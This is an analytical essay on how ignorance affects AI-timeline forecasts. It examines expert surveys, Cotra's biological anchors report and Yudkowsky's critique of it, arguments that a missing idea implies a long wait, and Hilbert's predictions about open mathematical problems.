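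In both 2016 and 2023, Grace's team found no significant relationship between a researcher's HLMI date and two other rough measures of knowledge, citations and years in the field. Where researchers had studied did predict their dates. In 2016, the median was 30 years away for those who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years for those who took it in North America. It seems unlikely that the North American group was ignorant enough about AI, relative to the Asian group, to explain that gap.

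### A question with deeper ignorance

Researchers can measure whether a machine does a job well, but there is no agreed test for whether it has *subjective experience*, the capacity to perceive and feel from its own point of view. Philosophers also disagree about what would produce such experience. If ignorance leads experts to give later dates, their forecasts for conscious AI should be later than their forecasts for HLMI.

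*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) asked 582 AI researchers this question in May 2024. Its sample came from the list of authors that Grace's team compiled for the 2023 survey, so the two surveys are unusually easy to compare. The median answer was 2050, three years later than the median for HLMI.

The extra ignorance appears as a wider spread of dates. On fixed-probability questions, the researchers' median answers were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The wait for 90% was 2.9 times the wait for 50%, a higher ratio than in any of Müller and Bostrom's groups. The researchers also gave a median chance of 10%, and an average of 29%, that AI would never have subjective experience. These answers look much more like the correct response to ignorance than like the error of stating long timelines.

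However, ignorance could have pushed the date for subjective experience back to 2050. It might not require great ability, and some researchers thought that existing systems might already have it. The average chance given for 2024 was 12%, though the median was 1%. If subjective experience is easier to reach than HLMI, researchers might otherwise have given it an earlier date. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

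This time the question format made no significant difference to the median, but it did affect the probabilities for the near years. Researchers asked directly for a probability for 2034 gave a median of 25%, while curves fitted to the fixed-probability answers imply about 12%. For 2100, the direct question gave a lower figure than the fixed-probability question, 70% compared with 90%. The direct question thus produced a wider forecast, as we would expect from the experiments on overprecision and on "fifty-fifty".

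These answers aren't fully consistent either. The average researcher's curve reaches 83% by 2200, which leaves at most 17% for "never", not 29%. The mismatch is partly due to the fixed-probability format, which made people name a year for 90% even if they thought the chance would never get that high.

One finding does favour Yudkowsky's claim, since researchers with less experience of the newest systems gave later dates. The median date was 2043 among those who used generative AI more than once a day, 2050 among those who used it about once a month, and 2088 among those who had tried it once or twice and stopped. But Dreksler and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and only 27 people were in the group that had stopped. Researchers who already doubted AI would also have had less reason to use it.

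### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) extends the record to spring 2026 with the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists, which could be some time after it appears.

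The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. Their overall chance of AGI reaches 50% later than 2050, because these dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. For an overall chance of 50%, the forecast that assumes AGI before 2100 has to reach 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That point lies halfway between the median and the upper quartile, at about 2057.

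Even 2057 isn't anybody's forecast, because it combines the median answers to separate questions. Suppose a panel has three members:

| | Chance before 2100 | Median date if it happens by then | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 50% | 2040 | 2100 |
| Second member | 80% | 2080 | about 2085 |
| Third member | 95% | 2050 | about 2051 |

The median answers are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's, but the median of the members' own overall medians is about 2085.

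With that caution, the LEAP figures imply a 20% chance by 2039. With a median of 2057, the chance by 2039 would be 25% under a constant hazard rate and 30% under pure ignorance, so the experts were claiming only a little knowledge that AGI isn't close. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 if AGI comes this century. That is three years earlier than the experts' date, though most of the superforecasters presumably knew less about AI.

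## The biological anchors forecast and the argument about humility

Survey respondents rarely explain how they reached their dates, so it is hard to tell how ignorance affected their answers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, showed every step of her forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She estimated when somebody could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She didn't know how much computing power that would take, so she spread her probability over a very wide range. She also warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

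### From brains to dates

Cotra first asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. She based her answer on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about a thousand times the computation a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network learns from tasks that last seconds | 10³¹ |
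| Genome | The network has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks that last hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks that last months or years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Longer tasks take more computation to train for because the network has to do more work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. According to Epoch AI's explanation of the model, Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The three horizon anchors together got 65%, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety.

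She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much the biggest project would spend. From these she worked out the largest training run anyone could afford in each future year. The probability for that year was the share of her distribution that such a run would cover. Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

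In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036. She had decided that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could quickly help build the rest, and that training on short tasks might produce such an AI. She attributed the changes mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. She has since given a less demanding milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2031 or 2032.

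### Humbali's argument

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks the report in a dialogue between himself and several partly imaginary opponents. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a human brain does 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers did so in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive around then.

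Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. Yudkowsky thinks brains and computers use computation as differently as they use energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI in the year when engineers can first supply a computer with 20 watts.

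Humbali, Yudkowsky's satirical champion of humility, defends Moravec by arguing that an uncertain person should widen the forecast but keep it centred on 2010, since that is the only anchor available. When someone proposes a new anchor, the 10⁴³ operations that evolution supposedly needed to produce the human brain, Humbali switches to it and says that any new error is equally likely to lie in either direction. Yudkowsky replies that an irrelevant number can't supply the centre of a forecast. Widening the error bars doesn't help if we have no reason to think the truth is as likely to be above the number as below it. He thinks the right answer to Moravec's question was "I don't know."

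Yudkowsky also claims that such estimates are usually too high, because researchers keep learning how an AI could be built with less computation. Someone with no idea how to design a mind would have to plan on re-running evolution. Gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks by repeated small corrections, had already cut the estimated computation by a factor of about ten billion, and he expected further discoveries to cut it again.

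This seems to make Cotra's forecast a *soft upper bound*, a date by which AI will probably have arrived by her route or one that needs less compute. A character called OpenPhil suggests this, but Yudkowsky rejects it because he doubts that Cotra's route would work at all. He expected a brain-sized version of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. OpenPhil answers that if the route might fail, the compute required could exceed Cotra's figure, so Yudkowsky can't also call the figure predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice to that". He says we can learn very little about the date from the biological estimate, and that he thinks Cotra's dates are too late because of his own model of AI. So ignorance of future methods is a reason to expect an earlier date only for someone who already believes that the known method would work.

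Humbali returns near the end with an argument about *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Cotra does, so he concentrates his probability in fewer years, which gives his forecast lower entropy. Humbali concludes that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move toward higher entropy and therefore toward a later median.

Yudkowsky responds with an extreme case. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a very ignorant forecaster might put the median another 50,000 years away. That forecast has enormous entropy, but it also implies about a 98 or 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, and even Humbali calls that overconfident. Humbali then claims that a median thirty years away is about as uncertain as anybody could be, but this claim only presents a favourite guess as humility.

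The error is easy to see with a lognormal forecast. Doubling its median adds one bit of entropy, and so does doubling its width, sigma:

| Forecast | Median | Sigma | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 years | 1 | 5% |
| Median doubled | 20 years | 1 | 1% |
| Sigma doubled | 10 years | 2 | 21% |

Both changes add the same amount of uncertainty by Humbali's own measure, entropy, but one cuts the near-term probability to a fifth and the other quadruples it. Wanting more entropy is therefore no reason to prefer a later median.

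Yudkowsky makes his own forecasts a little later because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects. He objects when Humbali asks for later dates merely because a forecast could be wrong, without evidence that it is too early.

Yudkowsky declines to name a median year for AGI, and says only that his behaviour seems to imply one well before 2050. This is hard to score, because AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2040 would both fit. Cotra gave probabilities for particular years and published the inputs behind them, so other people could find her mistakes.

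### A bound or a best guess

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report was useful for bounding the date, not for pinpointing it. Cotra had written that by the time anyone could afford her route, somebody might well have used it or found a cheaper one, which would make her probabilities too low. But she also listed distortions in the other direction, and she told readers to treat the results as "a rough central estimate". She thought the model overstated the chance for very near years such as 2025, when a lack of data or testing could hold AI back, and understated it for years as distant as 2075.

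Karnofsky explains that Cotra thought her median was probably too late for structural reasons, but she adjusted toward a later date, partly because of a generic "burden of proof". He made a larger adjustment of the same kind, and his median was about 2060. He says his case against shorter timelines would rest mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them and on that burden of proof. This is close to the habit Yudkowsky complains about, because Karnofsky chooses a later date for lack of reasons to expect an early one, without naming an obstacle. One commenter replied that the burden should be reversed when people decide what to do, because preparing for an early date also helps if AI comes late.

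Yudkowsky also suspected that the report's forecast followed a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky thought the rule fitted past forecasts only loosely. He added that people who used Cotra's report had reached very different medians, from fifteen years or less to his own forty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls changing her inputs to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030.

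Yudkowsky thinks such freedom suggests that people start with a date and look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo says that working with the model changed his intuitions, not the other way round. But as *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) points out, Kokotajlo discarded the biological anchors and used his own estimates of the computation required. He was defending Cotra's framework, while Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing the anchors.

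In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Carl Shulman defended the framework's emphasis on computing power, arguing that it had grown by many powers of ten while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing power would let old methods match modern ones.

Paul Christiano offered evidence from chess that partly supports each of them. Modern algorithms would have cut the computing cost of winning the 1995 world computer championship to about a fiftieth of what the winner spent, and modern hardware would have cut it to less than a thousandth. But algorithms mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs couldn't reach it however much computing power they had. A forecaster who measured progress on an old, easy target could therefore badly underestimate what new algorithms contribute at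 the frontier.

### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra made roughly this mistake, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox comparing the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Crox mainly assessed Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, but most of the criticisms also apply to Cotra's. She and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. They left out the growing length of training runs, and they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year when the actual figure was 200%. In total, effective computing power for training grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold they had forecast. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference.

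A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and the middle of Cotra's distribution was about twelve powers of ten higher. If growth stays constant from 2020, the date when someone can afford that much is:

| Assumed growth | Yearly multiple | Date |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6 | 2042 |
| The same, but with algorithms improving as fast as in Cotra's main source | 4.7 | 2038 |
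| As Epoch AI measured | 10.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow eventually. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's fuller model, he got 2030.

The second row shows the effect of a judgement Cotra made with little evidence. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, partly because researchers can aim at a benchmark but not at an AI that doesn't exist yet. She acknowledged that others might reasonably adjust in the opposite direction. Her adjustment accounts for about a quarter of the total shortfall in growth. A larger part came from the study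 itself, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and algorithms improve much faster on hard ones.

The width of Cotra's distribution barely delayed her forecast date. Alexander reports that the dates hardly change if we keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network trained on tasks lasting hours or days, because the extreme anchors cancel each other out. Moderate errors in the anchors also matter less than they seem to. At the growth Cotra expected, overestimating the requirement tenfold delays the date by less than two years.

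*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that absurd estimates discredit the method that produced them, even if they cancel out. It compares Cotra to an economist who gives a sensible central forecast for growth, but also a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of helpful aliens. This objection is a reason to distrust her distribution, but it doesn't explain why the date was late.

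The forecast was too narrow in one respect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. If she had let algorithmic progress vary from 30% to 200% a year, the date in the simple calculation would have ranged from 2042 to 2033. She told readers how little she knew about this input, but she didn't include that uncertainty in her probabilities.

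Alexander says Cotra's forecast is about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with current opinion, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 gave answers that imply a median of about 2057 for AGI, slightly later than Cotra's date for transformative AI. The growth rates are a firmer test of the forecast because people have measured them.

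Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. Alexander credits him with seeing that people would probably find some way to build advanced AI before the 2050s. But Alexander thinks the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared, since progress has come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts models that do extra computation before answering as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, but Alexander thinks that change was too small to qualify.

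Someone in 2020 who knew only that AI research had gone 64 years without success would have put the median at 2084, with a 15% chance by 2031. Cotra's anchors and trends moved the median up to 2052 but lowered the chance by 2031 to 10%. Ignorance of how much computation AI needs therefore didn't make her forecast late. It was late mainly because she used a growth rate from an unrepresentative task. She and Karnofsky also pushed their dates later out of caution where evidence was thin. Only that caution resembles the error Yudkowsky attributes to experts.

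## The argument that a missing idea means a long wait

Cotra assumed that methods much like those of 2020 would produce transformative AI once somebody could afford enough computation. Many researchers argue instead that current methods lack something essential to intelligence, that nobody knows how to supply it, and that AGI is therefore far off. This turns Yudkowsky's "I don't see how to do the thing" into an argument, but one can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion.

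Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are the wrong route to AGI. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander doesn't say when either of them expects AGI. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress on tests of AI reasoning, once said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into LLMs. The remark, quoted again in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026), gives the length of a delay but no arrival date, so it would fit AGI in 2032 or in 2080.

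Some people who accept the premises expect a fairly short wait. In early 2025, an essay on the forum LessWrong argued that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI. But its author thought that few major insights remained to be found, and guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away. When asked, the author said the guess came from the number and size of the missing ideas, and rejected a fifty-year wait unless a ban or a catastrophe intervened.

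The most quoted evidence for the first premise is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A panel of 24 experienced researchers ran it for a report on the field's future and received 475 responses, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Seventy-six percent of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports this result, but the question covered all current approaches, not only language models.

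The 76% figure doesn't measure when researchers expect AGI. A researcher who expected a new approach to deliver AGI by 2030 would have given the same answer as one who expected no AGI before 2100. Measuring how long researchers expect to wait requires surveys that ask them, such as LEAP, whose experts' answers imply a median of about 2057. The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Only 31% of respondents, or about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, and AAAI (2025) cautioned that this group had selected itself.

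### Alexander's reply

Alexander grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how large a change that would be. He lists the landmarks on the way to today's LLMs:

| Date | Landmark | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | |
| 1967 | Networks with several layers | 8 to 17 |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | 43 |
| 2017 | The transformer, the network design behind LLMs | 7 |
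| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human feedback | 5 |
| 2024 | Models that reason at length before answering | 2 |

He then applies Lindy's law, which is the same as Gott's formula. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important idea is nine years. For an idea as important as deep learning, it is sixteen. The formula also gives a 25% chance that the idea will arrive within a third of the time already elapsed, which is three years for an idea like the transformer and about five for one like deep learning. Alexander points out that people who think LLMs alone will be enough expect AGI in about the same time. So even if LLMs can't become AGI, he says, AGI could still arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

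This is a good answer to anyone who treats "we need a new paradigm" as proof of a long wait. But it is incomplete as an estimate of the date, because Lindy's law gives the chance of *an* idea as important as the transformer, and the next such idea may not be the one AGI lacks. If landmark ideas arrived every five years on average and only one in five supplied a missing piece, a useful one would arrive every 25 years on average, with a median wait of about 17 years.

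Alexander also chose his list in hindsight. It follows the line of research that led to LLMs and leaves out ideas that once looked just as important, such as the expert systems of the 1980s. The gaps between entries may shrink partly because the last entries are so recent. We can't yet know whether historians in 2060 will rank the chatbots of 2022 beside deep learning, since many advances that excited researchers in the 1970s are now forgotten.

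The 43-year gap is the main warning. In 1970, three years after the multi-layer network, Lindy's law would have given a median wait of three years for the next landmark, and only a 7% chance that the wait would last until 2010. But the length of the gap depends on what counts as a landmark. Backpropagation, the method for training networks with many layers, was well known by 1986, and including it would split the gap into waits of 19 and 24 years. Much of the second wait was for faster computers and more data, so someone in 1995 who thought neural networks lacked an essential idea could have been wrong about what was missing.

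Alexander expects ideas to come faster than Lindy's law suggests. Later ideas may be harder to find, but the number of AI researchers has grown faster than ever before, and AI will soon contribute too. He also expects little delay between finding an idea and using it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time building computing power they now have. If scaling LLMs stops working, he thinks the leading companies will spend a few confused months trying existing proposals until one succeeds. This assumes that somebody has already had the missing idea, which the other side denies.

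### How many ideas, and how often

Numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose researchers find important ideas at random times, one every five years on average, and that AGI appears as soon as they have found all the missing ones.

| Missing ideas | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 86% | 3.5 years |
| Three | 0.8% | 32% | 13.4 years |
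| One or three, equally likely | 17% | 59% | 7.8 years |

The last row describes a forecaster who is unsure how much is missing. Her median is nearly eight years, but she still gives a 17% chance of AGI in the next two. Nearly all of that 17% comes from the possibility that a single idea is enough, which she considers 50% likely. If she reported only that "several ideas may be missing", a listener could easily think she had ruled out AGI in the next two years.

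A median of fifty years takes much stronger beliefs, and several quite different sets of beliefs produce it:

| Belief | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|
| One idea is missing, and such ideas come every 72 years | 13% |
| Three are missing, and they come every 19 years | 1.7% |
| Ten are missing, and they come every five years | less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Any number from 1 to 20 is missing, all equally likely, and they come every five years | 10% |

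The third and fourth forecasters agree about how often ideas arrive and have almost the same median. The third is sure that exactly ten ideas are missing, and so can practically rule out AGI in the next decade. The fourth is very unsure how many are missing and gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in that time. Someone who says "we don't even know what we're missing" is in the fourth forecaster's position and shouldn't claim the third's confidence. Davidson's model of AGI as a sequence of steps led to the same conclusion.

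The model leaves out several things that would lengthen the wait. Ideas may depend on one another or need computers that don't exist yet, and a discovery can reveal that more is missing than anyone thought. The model also leaves out the possibility that researchers find a way around a missing idea by spending more on computation, which would shorten the wait.

An older forecast shows how much uncertainty about the number of ideas needed can delay a predicted date. Epoch AI reviewed an "insights-based" model whose creators counted discoveries since 1945 at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 network design for handling sequences. They assumed a steady rate of discovery and, by default, used a distribution with a very long tail for the number of insights remaining. The model gave AGI a 4% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. At a steady rate, the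 total number of insights in 2100 would be about twice the 2022 total, so a 15% chance by 2100 implies an 85% chance that the field had less than half the insights it needed in 2022. Epoch AI's staff gave this model 3% of their weight, compared with 50% for Cotra's.

Even so, AGI could come soon under the model. It gives a 4% probability of AGI by 2030, several times what t/(t + M) would give with a median a thousand years away.

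### A forecast from missing insights

Tsvi, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong as TsviBT, makes the most careful version of the missing-idea argument. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% in the 45 or so years after that. His median was around 2075, with a long tail in case civilisation collapses or AGI is extremely hard to build. He called these "butt-numbers" and complained that a single probability mixes what he has a model of with what he doesn't.

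Tsvi thinks researchers will first make AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence, including gradient descent. He doubts they have enough of these ideas, though he doesn't hold this "super strongly". He thinks more money and staff help only a little, because most new researchers scale up or vary existing methods and some insights depend on earlier ones. This is his answer to people who, like Alexander, expect a larger field to find ideas faster.

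In a later debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi explained why the success of LLMs hadn't changed his mind. He argued that children work out most concepts for themselves and then attach words to them, while LLMs mostly absorb concepts that people have already put into text. He pointed to LLMs' poor performance on truly novel tasks and the huge amount of data they need. Readers had earlier asked what would surprise him, and he listed an AI that invents many concepts mathematicians find interesting, one that does insightful science on its own, and one that matches the LLMs of the time with a 300th of the training data. These examples make his belief easier to refute than a bare claim that something is missing.

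His opponent in the debate agreed that LLMs did badly on novel problems, but put the chance of a rapidly self-improving AI by 2029 at about 50%. He noted that AI companies had made two large changes of method in four years, first training chatbots on human feedback and then training models to reason. He added that developers can fail at a problem and try again, and that an AI good enough at AI research could help find whatever is still missing. He also mentioned the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers matched GPT-2, a 2019 model, using about as much text as a person learns from. Tsvi thinks none of this justifies inferring success on novel tasks from success on familiar ones.

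The same opponent admitted that his median had depended on whom he had talked to most recently. It was decades away after he talked with Tsvi and less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo. When one well-informed person's date moves that much without new data, the estimate of how many ideas are missing can't be based on much evidence.

Tsvi says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI needs, except that "it doesn't seem like we're there yet", but his 3% to 10% for the early years is well below what pure ignorance would give. With a median 52 years away, pure ignorance would give 16% within ten years and 22% within fifteen. His figure is close to what the model gives if exactly two ideas are missing and such ideas come about every 31 years, which is 4% within ten years and 9% within fifteen. If he thought ideas came every five years, he would have to be nearly 90%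 sure that more than one was missing, and even that wouldn't be enough to produce a figure as low as his.

So Tsvi's low figure rests mostly on his belief that the ideas AGI needs come slowly. He gives reasons for this belief, and he says the figure would be even lower if he hadn't allowed for his model being wrong, so acknowledging his ignorance raises his near-term probability. A critic can dispute his reasons, but Tsvi isn't making the error of inferring "not soon" from "I don't know how". He also says he has no idea how many people will be doing original research in 15 years, which suggests that his early range should perhaps be wider.

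### Treating uncertainty as safety

People sometimes draw a different conclusion from ignorance, that there is nothing to fear. Alexander named this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason from "we have literally no idea how this will go" to "it'll be fine". He says people applied it to timelines for years, treating a complete lack of knowledge about when AGI would come as a reason not to worry about it.

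Alexander's main target was the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that human extinction through AI is one distant possibility among many. Alexander replied by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but that wouldn't make it harmless. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't make it safer either, because the probabilities would depend on how finely we divided the list. In the experiments on partition dependence, people's probabilities shifted for a similar reason.

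Tsvi thinks AGI will probably take decades, but he also thinks it will kill everyone if it arrives before researchers learn how to control it. He argues for long timelines because he wants more people to work on projects that would take twenty or fifty years to produce results.

Alexander's rule for total uncertainty is to give any statement a 50% chance. This doesn't work for dates because it puts the median at whatever year the question names, as "fifty-fifty" answers in surveys do.

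## Open problems in mathematics

Many mathematical problems have stayed open because nobody had the method for solving them, and the date of a proof marks exactly when the wait ended. People rarely argue for long about whether a proof is correct, though they could argue for years about whether a machine counts as AGI. Mathematicians have also sometimes predicted how long a problem would take to solve.

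### Hilbert's three problems

Around 1920 David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, gave a lecture in Göttingen on problems in number theory that look simple but are very hard, and he named three. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The third problem was to prove that 2 to the power of √2 is *transcendental*, meaning that it isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

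| Problem | Hilbert's forecast | Solved | Chance within ten years of 1920, from the problem's age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | He was very hopeful of living to see it | November 2026 | 14% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Perhaps his youngest listeners would live to see it | 1994 | 3% |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | Nobody in the hall would live to see it | 1930 | 33% |

The problems were solved in exactly the reverse of the order Hilbert predicted. He lived to see the solution of the problem he thought would outlast everyone, but he died in 1943, 83 years before the solution of the one he hoped to see solved. His forecast for Fermat's Last Theorem was nearly right, since a listener aged 20 in 1920 would have been 94 when Andrew Wiles completed the proof.

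The story comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard the lecture as a student and told the story to Hilbert's biographer, Constance Reid. Cosgrave quotes her account in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*. *Autour du septième problème de Hilbert*, by Haristoy and Oudet, gives the same ranking but relies partly on Siegel, so it may not be independent. The story is more credible because Siegel reminded Hilbert of the remark in a letter about ten years later, and because Reid wrote her account when the other two problems were still open, so nobody could have adjusted the ranking to make it the reverse of what happened.

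Hilbert's reasons, as Siegel remembered them, fit Yudkowsky's claim well, since Hilbert gave later dates to the problems he had less idea how to solve. He was hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis because there had been much recent progress. He put Fermat's Last Theorem later because it apparently demanded entirely new methods. Siegel recalled no reason for the third forecast, but when Hilbert first posed that problem in 1900, he said that solving it must lead to "entirely new methods", and according to Haristoy and Oudet nobody had made any progress on it by then.

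Haristoy and Oudet point out that Hilbert was right that new methods were needed. But the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Gelfond supplied the main one in 1929 by building on a technique that George Pólya had used in a theorem Cosgrave dates to 1916. Part of the method was already in print, then, when Hilbert gave his lecture. Siegel soon extended Gelfond's result to 2^√2 but declined to publish, and another Russian, Rodion Kuzmin, published a proof in 1930.

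Hilbert gave no probabilities. If he was 95% sure that nobody would solve the third problem in the next fifty years, and thought a solution equally likely in each of those years, he gave it about a 1% chance of being solved in the first ten. The last column of the table shows the chance that t/(t + T) would have given. For the third problem it is 33%, because only twenty years had passed since Hilbert posed it. However, Haristoy and Oudet trace the question back to Leonhard Euler, and counting from his book of 1748 would cut the figure to 5%. Either figure makes an early proof much more likely than Hilbert's remark did.

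Hilbert's single ranking of three problems can't show much about experts in general. A random ordering would have been exactly backwards one time in six, and writers repeat this story because he got the order wrong. The Riemann hypothesis also counts against a simple bias toward late dates. Hilbert predicted an early proof because he could see progress, and his date was more than eighty years too early.

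### How long conjectures stay open

A large set of conjectures gives a better idea of how long such waits usually last. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and solved, and updated the list in 2020. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator so that it could include the unsolved conjectures. For each age, the estimator takes the conjectures that had stayed open that long and calculates the fraction that mathematicians then solved.

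A constant hazard rate of about 1 in 170 per year, or a half-life of 117 years, fits the results closely. Davidson used the same annual figure as one of his comparisons for AGI. For someone who knows only that a conjecture is notable, this rate gives an 80% interval of 18 to 389 years until a solution and a 6% chance of one within ten years. So a mathematician who says "probably not in my lifetime" about a new conjecture is often making a reasonable forecast, even if the only reason is that nobody knows how to prove it.

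But a constant rate is surprising, because mathematicians should solve the easier conjectures first, so those still open after two centuries should be harder and have a lower hazard rate. The growing number of mathematicians might have cancelled this out. The way people remember conjectures could also hide a falling rate. Bergal suggests that hard conjectures are more likely to become notable, which would remove many quick solutions from the list, and that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the remembered ones look easier than they were. There are also few data points at the oldest ages, so the close fit is weak evidence that age makes no difference.

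The rate predicted the early history of the Millennium Prize Problems fairly well. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. At 1 in 170 per year, mathematicians should have solved about one of them in the next 25 years, and they solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

Older forecasts about computers and mathematics tend to be too vague to test in this way. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers once predicted that computers would completely revolutionise pure mathematical research "during the next century". That prediction gives a latest date but no probability that the change would happen within the first ten or thirty years.

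*Wave 2* (2025), from LEAP, the expert panel whose AGI forecasts appeared earlier, collected answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025. They estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. An assisted solution would count only if a panel of five specialists agreed that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI.

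One of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The table compares them with the panel's, and with what the historical rate implies for the six problems that were still open:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rate, with or without AI | 11% | 38% |
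| Median LEAP expert | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 40% | 80% |

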